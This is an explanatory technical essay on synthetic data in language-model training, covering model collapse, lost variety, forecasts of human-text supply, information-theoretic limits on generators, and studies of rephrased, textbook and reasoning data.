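The first round removes 64% of the variance, whereas refitting to 100 unselected draws would be expected to remove 1%. In this example, the average never rises much above 2 because each round selects only from the model's current outputs, which become less varied.

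A real model can do better than this, because learning to solve one problem may help it solve harder ones. Developers also add new prompts and penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Lambert associates collapse mostly with repetitive, unfiltered output from a single model, and thinks developers can largely avoid it by using real data, varied teachers, removal of duplicates and strong filters. This is his reading of current practice, though the experiments above support what he says about real data and filtering.

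Checking answers for correctness doesn't preserve variety among the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by one method 90% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and both work. If a developer keeps 16 correct solutions to a problem, there is a 19% chance that none uses the second method. A model trained on these solutions may then use that method less often and do worse on problems where only that method works.

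A developer can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on a single attempt with the share of problems it solves at least once in, say, 100 attempts. If single-attempt accuracy rises while the share solved in 100 attempts falls, the model has become more reliable at its usual solutions but has lost some of the less common ones.

### Variety within and across models

Recent measurements show some loss of variety after a single round. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave noticeably higher probabilities to tokens in its own generated text than to tokens in unseen text, while the base model showed no such difference. A student model trained on the fine-tuned model's output would therefore see too many predictable tokens. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a generator improved by reinforcement learning became repetitive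 at scale. Neither result shows how quickly variety disappears over many rounds of post-training.

Variety across models also matters, because one model can supply what another has lost. Suppose five models learn from separate samples, and each has a 37% chance of missing a rare fact. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.7%. If all five instead learn only from one teacher that has a 37% chance of missing it, that chance rises to at least 37%. Open projects run this risk when they reuse the same teachers' answers, as Olmo 3 did with answers from QwQ-32B.

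*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for maintaining different models to protect against a narrowing range of ideas. Exchanging data with other models can also help a model recover facts it has lost, provided those models don't have the same gaps. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that most research on collapse has studied models trained on their own output, although in practice models also learn from one another.

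Random sampling removes rare material whether or not it is true. A correct warning about an unusual drug reaction is as likely to disappear as an equally uncommon false rumour. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities whose languages have little text online, discusses the view that repeated training could remove false information and biases. It may remove some, but random sampling can't do this reliably. Keeping the warning and removing the rumour requires a source or a reader that can distinguish them.

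## Whether synthetic text can replace human pretraining text

Keeping human text in the training set protects a model from collapse, but it doesn't make the set larger. Pretraining datasets have grown much faster than the supply of public human writing, so developers want to know whether synthetic text can extend that supply or even replace it.

### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would use up the available high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the date to around 2028. The 2022 paper had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from books, papers and similar sources. Later research found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform models trained on those sources, which raised the estimate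 fivefold. Other research found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

The revised calculation starts with Google's index, which has roughly 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of text. At about four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty, that comes to 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of this was good enough to use, and counted each usable token three to five times to allow for repetition. This gives a range from about 150 trillion tokens (510 × 0.1 × 3) to about 1,000 trillion (510 × 0.4 × 5), and their central estimate was 300 trillion. The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

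The date when developers will run out of human text is uncertain, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. It also depends on how they use the text. Many train a small model on far more text than would be efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Taken to an extreme, this practice could have exhausted the stock by 2025.

Epoch AI, the research group behind these forecasts, kept its estimate between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens in its 2025 report *AI in 2030*. The report says the largest training runs could use all of that text before 2030, but that progress probably won't stop, because developers can also train on images, video and synthetic data. Quantity doesn't limit the use of synthetic text, since OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year.

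New web pages are also becoming a less reliable source of human writing. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports research in which one in three new pages showed signs of AI generation. A developer who gathers recent pages will also collect a good deal of synthetic text without having chosen or checked it.

### What a generator can't add

A model can't write down a fact about the world that neither its training text nor its prompt contains, except by luck. Let W be the facts about the world, X everything the generator draws on, and S the synthetic text. If S depends on W only through X, then

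I(W; S) ≤ I(W; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a hospital has eight wards and one of them handles lithium prescriptions. Learning which one is worth three bits, because 2³ is 8. If the generator has never had access to that fact, a million generated pages about the hospital contain zero bits about it. The pages may still name a ward, and a student model may learn the guess as a fact.

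This argument correctly limits what the text contains, but it doesn't determine how much of that a student model learns. Rewriting a fact in many ways doesn't increase the right-hand side of the inequality, but EntiGraph's results suggest that it can greatly increase how much the student retains.

X also includes the generator's entire training set and every document in its prompt. Text from a generator trained on trillions of tokens can therefore contain many facts that are new to a student trained on 20 billion. A generator can also write out what follows from two documents taken together. In information theory, these conclusions add no information to the documents, just as the product of two large numbers adds none to the numbers. But deriving the conclusions still takes computation, and a student can learn from seeing the work.

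A verifier can add information that the generator lacks. If V is the verifier's set of verdicts, the limit rises to I(W; X, V). Each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, when half of all attempts pass. If only 1% pass, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. The verifier also needs access to the relevant part of the world. Running a program can reveal how a software library behaves, but only someone with the hospital's records can confirm which ward handles lithium.

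### Information gain in post-training

Gan, in *Towards A Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, uses information theory to explain why synthetic data helps when a developer has only a few real examples. Gan calls the approach a "reverse bottleneck" and defines information gain as

ΔI = H(M(p)) − I(h(eₚ), M(p)).

H(M(p)) is the entropy, or total information, of the output that generator M writes for prompt p. The second term is the part of that information that comes from the prompt. If an output contains eight bits and three come from the prompt, the gain is five bits. Gan derives an upper limit on the student's error on new examples, and this limit falls as the gain rises. A generator that only restates its prompts would help a student little.

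This doesn't contradict the earlier inequality, because ΔI measures information that wasn't in the prompt, whether or not it is true. A generator that picks the lithium ward at random adds three bits to ΔI and none to I(W; S). Gan treats faithfulness as a separate benefit alongside diversity, and a developer needs both. The analysis also assumes that the generator already contains information that isn't in the prompt. In post-training, that information comes mostly from pretraining, so the analysis can't show that human pretraining text is unnecessary.

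### Rewriting a small amount of human text

Rephrasing keeps the closest connection to human text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested how far it can extend a limited supply of human text. They trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, mainly using a tenth of the ideal amount of human text for each size (4 billion tokens instead of 40 billion for the largest model).

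Their system, SynPro, repeats three steps:

1. The pretraining model trains on the human documents and an initial set of rewrites, going through them repeatedly until its loss on separate reference text stops falling.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the models that do the rewriting. They earn rewards for clear writing, for staying faithful to the source, and for text that should teach the pretraining model something it hasn't yet learned.
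3. The updated models rewrite the same human documents again. The new versions join the training set, and pretraining continues.

One rewriting model rephrases documents, and the other turns them into formats such as questions and answers. The faithfulness reward requires a rephrased document to be similar to the original in meaning and structure, and at most 1.25 times as long. These limits are meant to stop the rewriter from adding its own knowledge.

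Yu and Xiong compared methods by calculating how many tokens of fresh human text would give the same test scores as each method. SynPro matched 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repeating the documents did. With the two larger models, it also outperformed training on the same amount of fresh human text.

That last result needs some caution because the third reward depends on how much the pretraining model's loss on a rewrite falls after it trains on Flan's templated test questions. This probably gives the rewrites an advantage over fresh web text by steering them towards a style that suits the benchmarks used to measure success. Still, the comparison with repetition shows that a model can learn much more from a document than it does by rereading the same wording.

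### Which rewrites help

Several large datasets use rephrasing. WRAP, from 2024, rewrites web pages in styles such as clear encyclopedia prose or questions and answers. Nemotron-CC adds condensed versions and lists of facts, and BeyondWeb also summarises pages or continues them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares rephrasing datasets and prompts by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 21 billion tokens each. The scores below are averages over 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and other skills.

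| Training data | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Filtered web text | 13.77 |
| Synthetic part of Nemotron-CC | Rephrased web text | 13.54 |
| REWIRE | Rephrased web text | 13.49 |
| FineWeb, most educational pages | Filtered web text | 11.82 |
| Cosmopedia | Model-written educational text | 10.33 |
| SYNTH | Wholly synthetic corpus | 10.03 |
| FineWeb, least educational pages | Web text | 8.83 |

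On this measure, the rephrased datasets were about as good as the best human text but no better. The researchers also tested individual prompts, mixing the rewrites in equal parts with FineWeb's most educational pages. Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt scored 14.58, while its four other prompts scored between 11.81 and 13.17. BeyondWeb's continuation prompt matched DCLM, and its summary prompt did slightly worse. Four new formats beat DCLM: maths word problems (15.31), tables (14.83), lists of frequently asked questions (14.45) and tutorials (14.30).

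Part of this advantage may come from the synthetic text resembling the tests. Turning pages into tables, each with a question and answer, raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. A model learns something useful from each format, but practice at answering questions will raise its average score over question-answering tests.

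Larger generators gave little benefit. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than the 27-billion version, which scored 14.76 with the maths format. Even when the student had 6.2 billion parameters, a 12-billion generator improved on the 1-billion one by only 0.21 points. A 27-billion-parameter model stores far more facts than a 1-billion one, so its data should have been clearly better if the gains came mainly from the generator's own knowledge. The result suggests that these students benefit mostly from how the rewrites present the page.

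The variety of a rewriting model's output mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. In a sample of maths rewrites, Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 supplied a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's data nevertheless scored higher, averaging 16.55 across the four formats against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. In a separate sample of 10,000 outputs from each, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's post-training had also included rewriting tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

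FinePhrase is a public dataset of 486 billion tokens built with SmolLM2. It took about 14,700 GPU-hours to generate, while REWIRE took roughly 352,000 to generate 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. FinePhrase's table format, mixed with human text, scored 17.18.

Rephrasing can also recover text that developers would normally throw away. A model trained half on the best FineWeb pages and half on rewritten versions of the worst ones scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for a model trained on the best pages alone. The stock estimates assume that 60% to 90% of web text is too poor to use, so rewriting some of it could extend the supply considerably, although rewriting can't add content to pages that have none.

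Commercial developers already use synthetic text on this scale and larger. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, DatologyAI generated about 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including rephrased web text, about 1 trillion multilingual tokens and 800 billion tokens of code. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token mixture for Trinity Large, they made up about 40% of it.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

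Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, studied the proportions more closely. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without quality filtering. Mistral 7B produced three kinds of synthetic text:

- clear, well-organised rewrites of Common Crawl pages;
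- the same kind of pages rewritten as conversations with questions and answers;
- new textbook chapters, with only the topics and outlines taken from Common Crawl.

They measured loss on human-written text from 14 subject areas and on Wikipedia articles. The table gives their main comparisons with Common Crawl alone.

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Either kind of rewrite, alone | No better, and worse for larger models |
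| One-third rewrites | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Two-thirds rewrites | Similar to one-third |
| Textbooks alone | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |

In a finer search, the best share of clear rewrites was about 30% at every size tested. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and datasets grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. The search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so 30% is a rough figure.

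FinePhrase found a much higher best share of synthetic text, between 60% and 80%. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, and replacing human writing in the training data naturally makes this harder. But FinePhrase mostly tested models with questions, which its synthetic formats resemble. The best share therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about broad language ability or about answering questions.

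The fivefold to tenfold speedup also depends on the comparison, which Kang and colleagues made against unfiltered web pages. In the FinePhrase experiments, FineWeb's least educational pages scored 8.83, while DCLM scored 13.77 without any synthetic text. Some of the speedup therefore probably came from removing clutter, which an ordinary filter could also have done.

To predict results for larger datasets, Kang and colleagues fitted the curve

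L(D) = B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and B, β and E are constants estimated from experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A curve fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of only 0.41%. The researchers then extended it to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times their largest run. Over that range, the part of the loss that can still fall would shrink to 33% of its value if β were 0.30, and to 40% if β were 0.25. Small errors in β therefore become significant.

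A second set of experiments held the data at 50 billion tokens and increased the size of the model. Larger models did slightly worse with two-thirds rewrites than with one-third, and the benefit of adding synthetic textbooks shrank. A mixture that works for a small model may therefore contain too much synthetic text for a large one. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

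Kang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 models as generators. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better rewrites than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion one, and its clear rewrites were consistently worse. These findings match FinePhrase's conclusion that the largest generator isn't worth the extra compute, although the two studies differ on how small a generator can be.

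### Textbooks written from scratch

Microsoft's phi models made textbook-style pretraining well known. A clear explanation followed by an exercise is meant to teach a model more per token than an average web page. The generator supplies most of the content from what it learned in training, so human text has less direct influence than in rephrasing.

According to Kang and colleagues, the Phi-4 report argues that synthetic text particularly helps reasoning in long training runs, when more web text adds little. The report also acknowledges weak grounding in facts and a greater risk of making things up. Both the benefit to reasoning and the weakness on facts are what we would expect from the information argument. A generator can write many correct exercises on fractions, because each follows from a few rules, but it can't work out the population of a town it has no data on.

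Textbook-style data also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because some exercises may be reworded test questions that the generator has memorised. A model trained on them could score well on the benchmark but poorly on unfamiliar problems. A model with narrow knowledge might also score well, since benchmarks tend to cover the same school subjects as textbooks.

Kang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by measuring loss on ordinary human writing instead of test scores. Models trained on their textbooks did badly on that measure, especially with small amounts of data. But the measure has the opposite weakness, because it excluded mathematics and code, where textbooks might have helped most, and penalised models for failing to predict kinds of writing that textbooks don't contain.

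Word counts don't explain why mixtures with about one-third synthetic text work well. Synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl, and words that were common in a test set but rare in training produced high losses. Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and the closest match to the test text, but the mixtures still outperformed it.

The results partly support the theory of model collapse. Rewrites caused no loss of performance in mixtures, while synthetic textbooks caused some of the damage that the theory predicts. Each model in the study trained on only one generation of synthetic text, so the experiments can't show what would happen if these models generated the training text for later ones.

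### Training on synthetic text alone

The strictest test is to train a student model on no human-written sentences. The FinePhrase experiments did this with their four formats, using rewrites by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. A student trained on DCLM alone scored 13.77.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half human |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
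| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The maths format did almost as well without human text, and the difference of 0.11 is small enough to be chance. It also beat DCLM, so a model trained on synthetic text alone can do better on these tests than one trained on good web pages. The other three formats lost more than a point without human text. The human text mostly restored everyday language and common sense, which maths problems and tutorials don't often need.

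These students still depended on human writing, because every rewrite started from a web page. SYNTH, a training corpus from the French company Pleias, is made entirely of synthetic text. It has 80 billion tokens, and its fine-tuned generators used only about 4,000 GPU-hours. In the comparison above, it scored 10.03, which was 3.74 points below DCLM and higher than only the least educational web pages.

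That result is a poor measure of SYNTH's full value. The students trained on 21 billion tokens, about a quarter of the corpus, and the tests covered only English and used short prompts. A model trained on a corpus meant to teach reasoning and conversation might do better if it could write a longer answer. Even so, the score does not support the idea that a wholly synthetic corpus can already replace good web text for general use.

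A student trained only on synthetic text still depends on human writing through its generator. The generators in the FinePhrase experiments learned English, and much else, from human text. None of these studies removes human writing from the generator's training, so they test whether one student can do without it in its own training data, but not whether the field as a whole can do without it.

Synthetic text could replace a great deal of human wording, but developers would still need a steady supply of new facts from outside the model. If researchers discover a new drug interaction next year, a generator trained this year can't include it unless someone supplies the trial report. The source could also be laboratory measurements, hospital records or a program's output, which a model then explains in words.

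### Adding reasoning data early or late

Most models first learn from general text and then practise reasoning in post-training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether that order matters. They pretrained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. One used only general text, including web pages, mathematics and code. In the others, 20% of the mixture was reasoning data in question-and-answer form:

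- a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens, with uneven quality;
- the 1.2 million examples of OpenThoughts 3, which are fewer and more carefully made;
- both collections together.

All four versions then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. If post-training could make up for the missing data, the first version should have caught up.

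Adding the large collection of reasoning data to pretraining raised the mathematics score by 28.4% and the code score by 9% before any post-training. The advantage of early reasoning data grew through SFT and reinforcement learning, and ended at 19% on difficult tests. Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT can't fully replace reasoning data in pretraining, even with more SFT.

Different data also seemed to work best at each stage. Variety helped most in pretraining (a gain of 11%) and quality helped most in SFT (15%). Adding many mixed-quality examples to SFT gave no average improvement and lowered mathematics scores by 5%, while adding just 0.4% more data, all of it high-quality, helped consistently. High-quality data in pretraining sometimes had a delayed benefit. Adding OpenThoughts 3 to the large collection made little difference at first but gave a further 4% gain after SFT.

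Repetition may account for some of the apparent benefit of variety. A fifth of 1 trillion tokens is 200 billion, but OpenThoughts 3 contains only about 10 billion. If every version used that share, the model trained on OpenThoughts 3 alone went through it about 20 times. The large collection could supply all 200 billion tokens without repetition. A fairer test of variety against quality would use enough high-quality examples to avoid repeating them.

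The amount of data also differed between stages. If the SFT examples were as long as those in OpenThoughts 3, they came to about 40 billion tokens, a fifth of the reasoning data in pretraining. The experiment shows that models given an ordinary amount of SFT didn't catch up. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer moved all 200 billion tokens to a later stage.

### What post-training can make up for

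More reinforcement learning could change the answer, because Akter and colleagues made only one pass through a single dataset. Leading companies now spend far more on it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of generated tokens. R1-Zero made large gains in competition mathematics through reinforcement learning without any example answers.

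But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from. If its chance is one in a million, all 100 attempts will almost certainly fail. Pretraining therefore affects which problems later training can use. Epoch AI raises a similar concern, that a model's own output may not demonstrate important abilities it has yet to learn. A developer can overcome this limit with a stronger teacher's answers, easier practice problems or tools, but each adds something the model didn't have.

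What a developer can repair also depends on what the model lacks. A base model that can give accurate information about medicines but rambles needs only a modest amount of SFT. A model pretrained on little mathematics can improve a good deal through post-training, though Akter and colleagues' results suggest that it will remain behind one trained on more mathematics during pretraining. A model that lacks facts needs many varied documents about them, and training on enough of those documents amounts to more pretraining.

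Gaps in synthetic data are difficult to fill when nobody has noticed them. Broad human text covers unusual subjects, dialects and situations without a developer having to think of them, while post-training data usually begins with a list of tasks. Developers can generate missing maths problems because maths tests expose the gap. But if no test covers how patients in a particular region describe chest pain, developers have no reason to generate examples, and the generator may be unable to produce those descriptions anyway.
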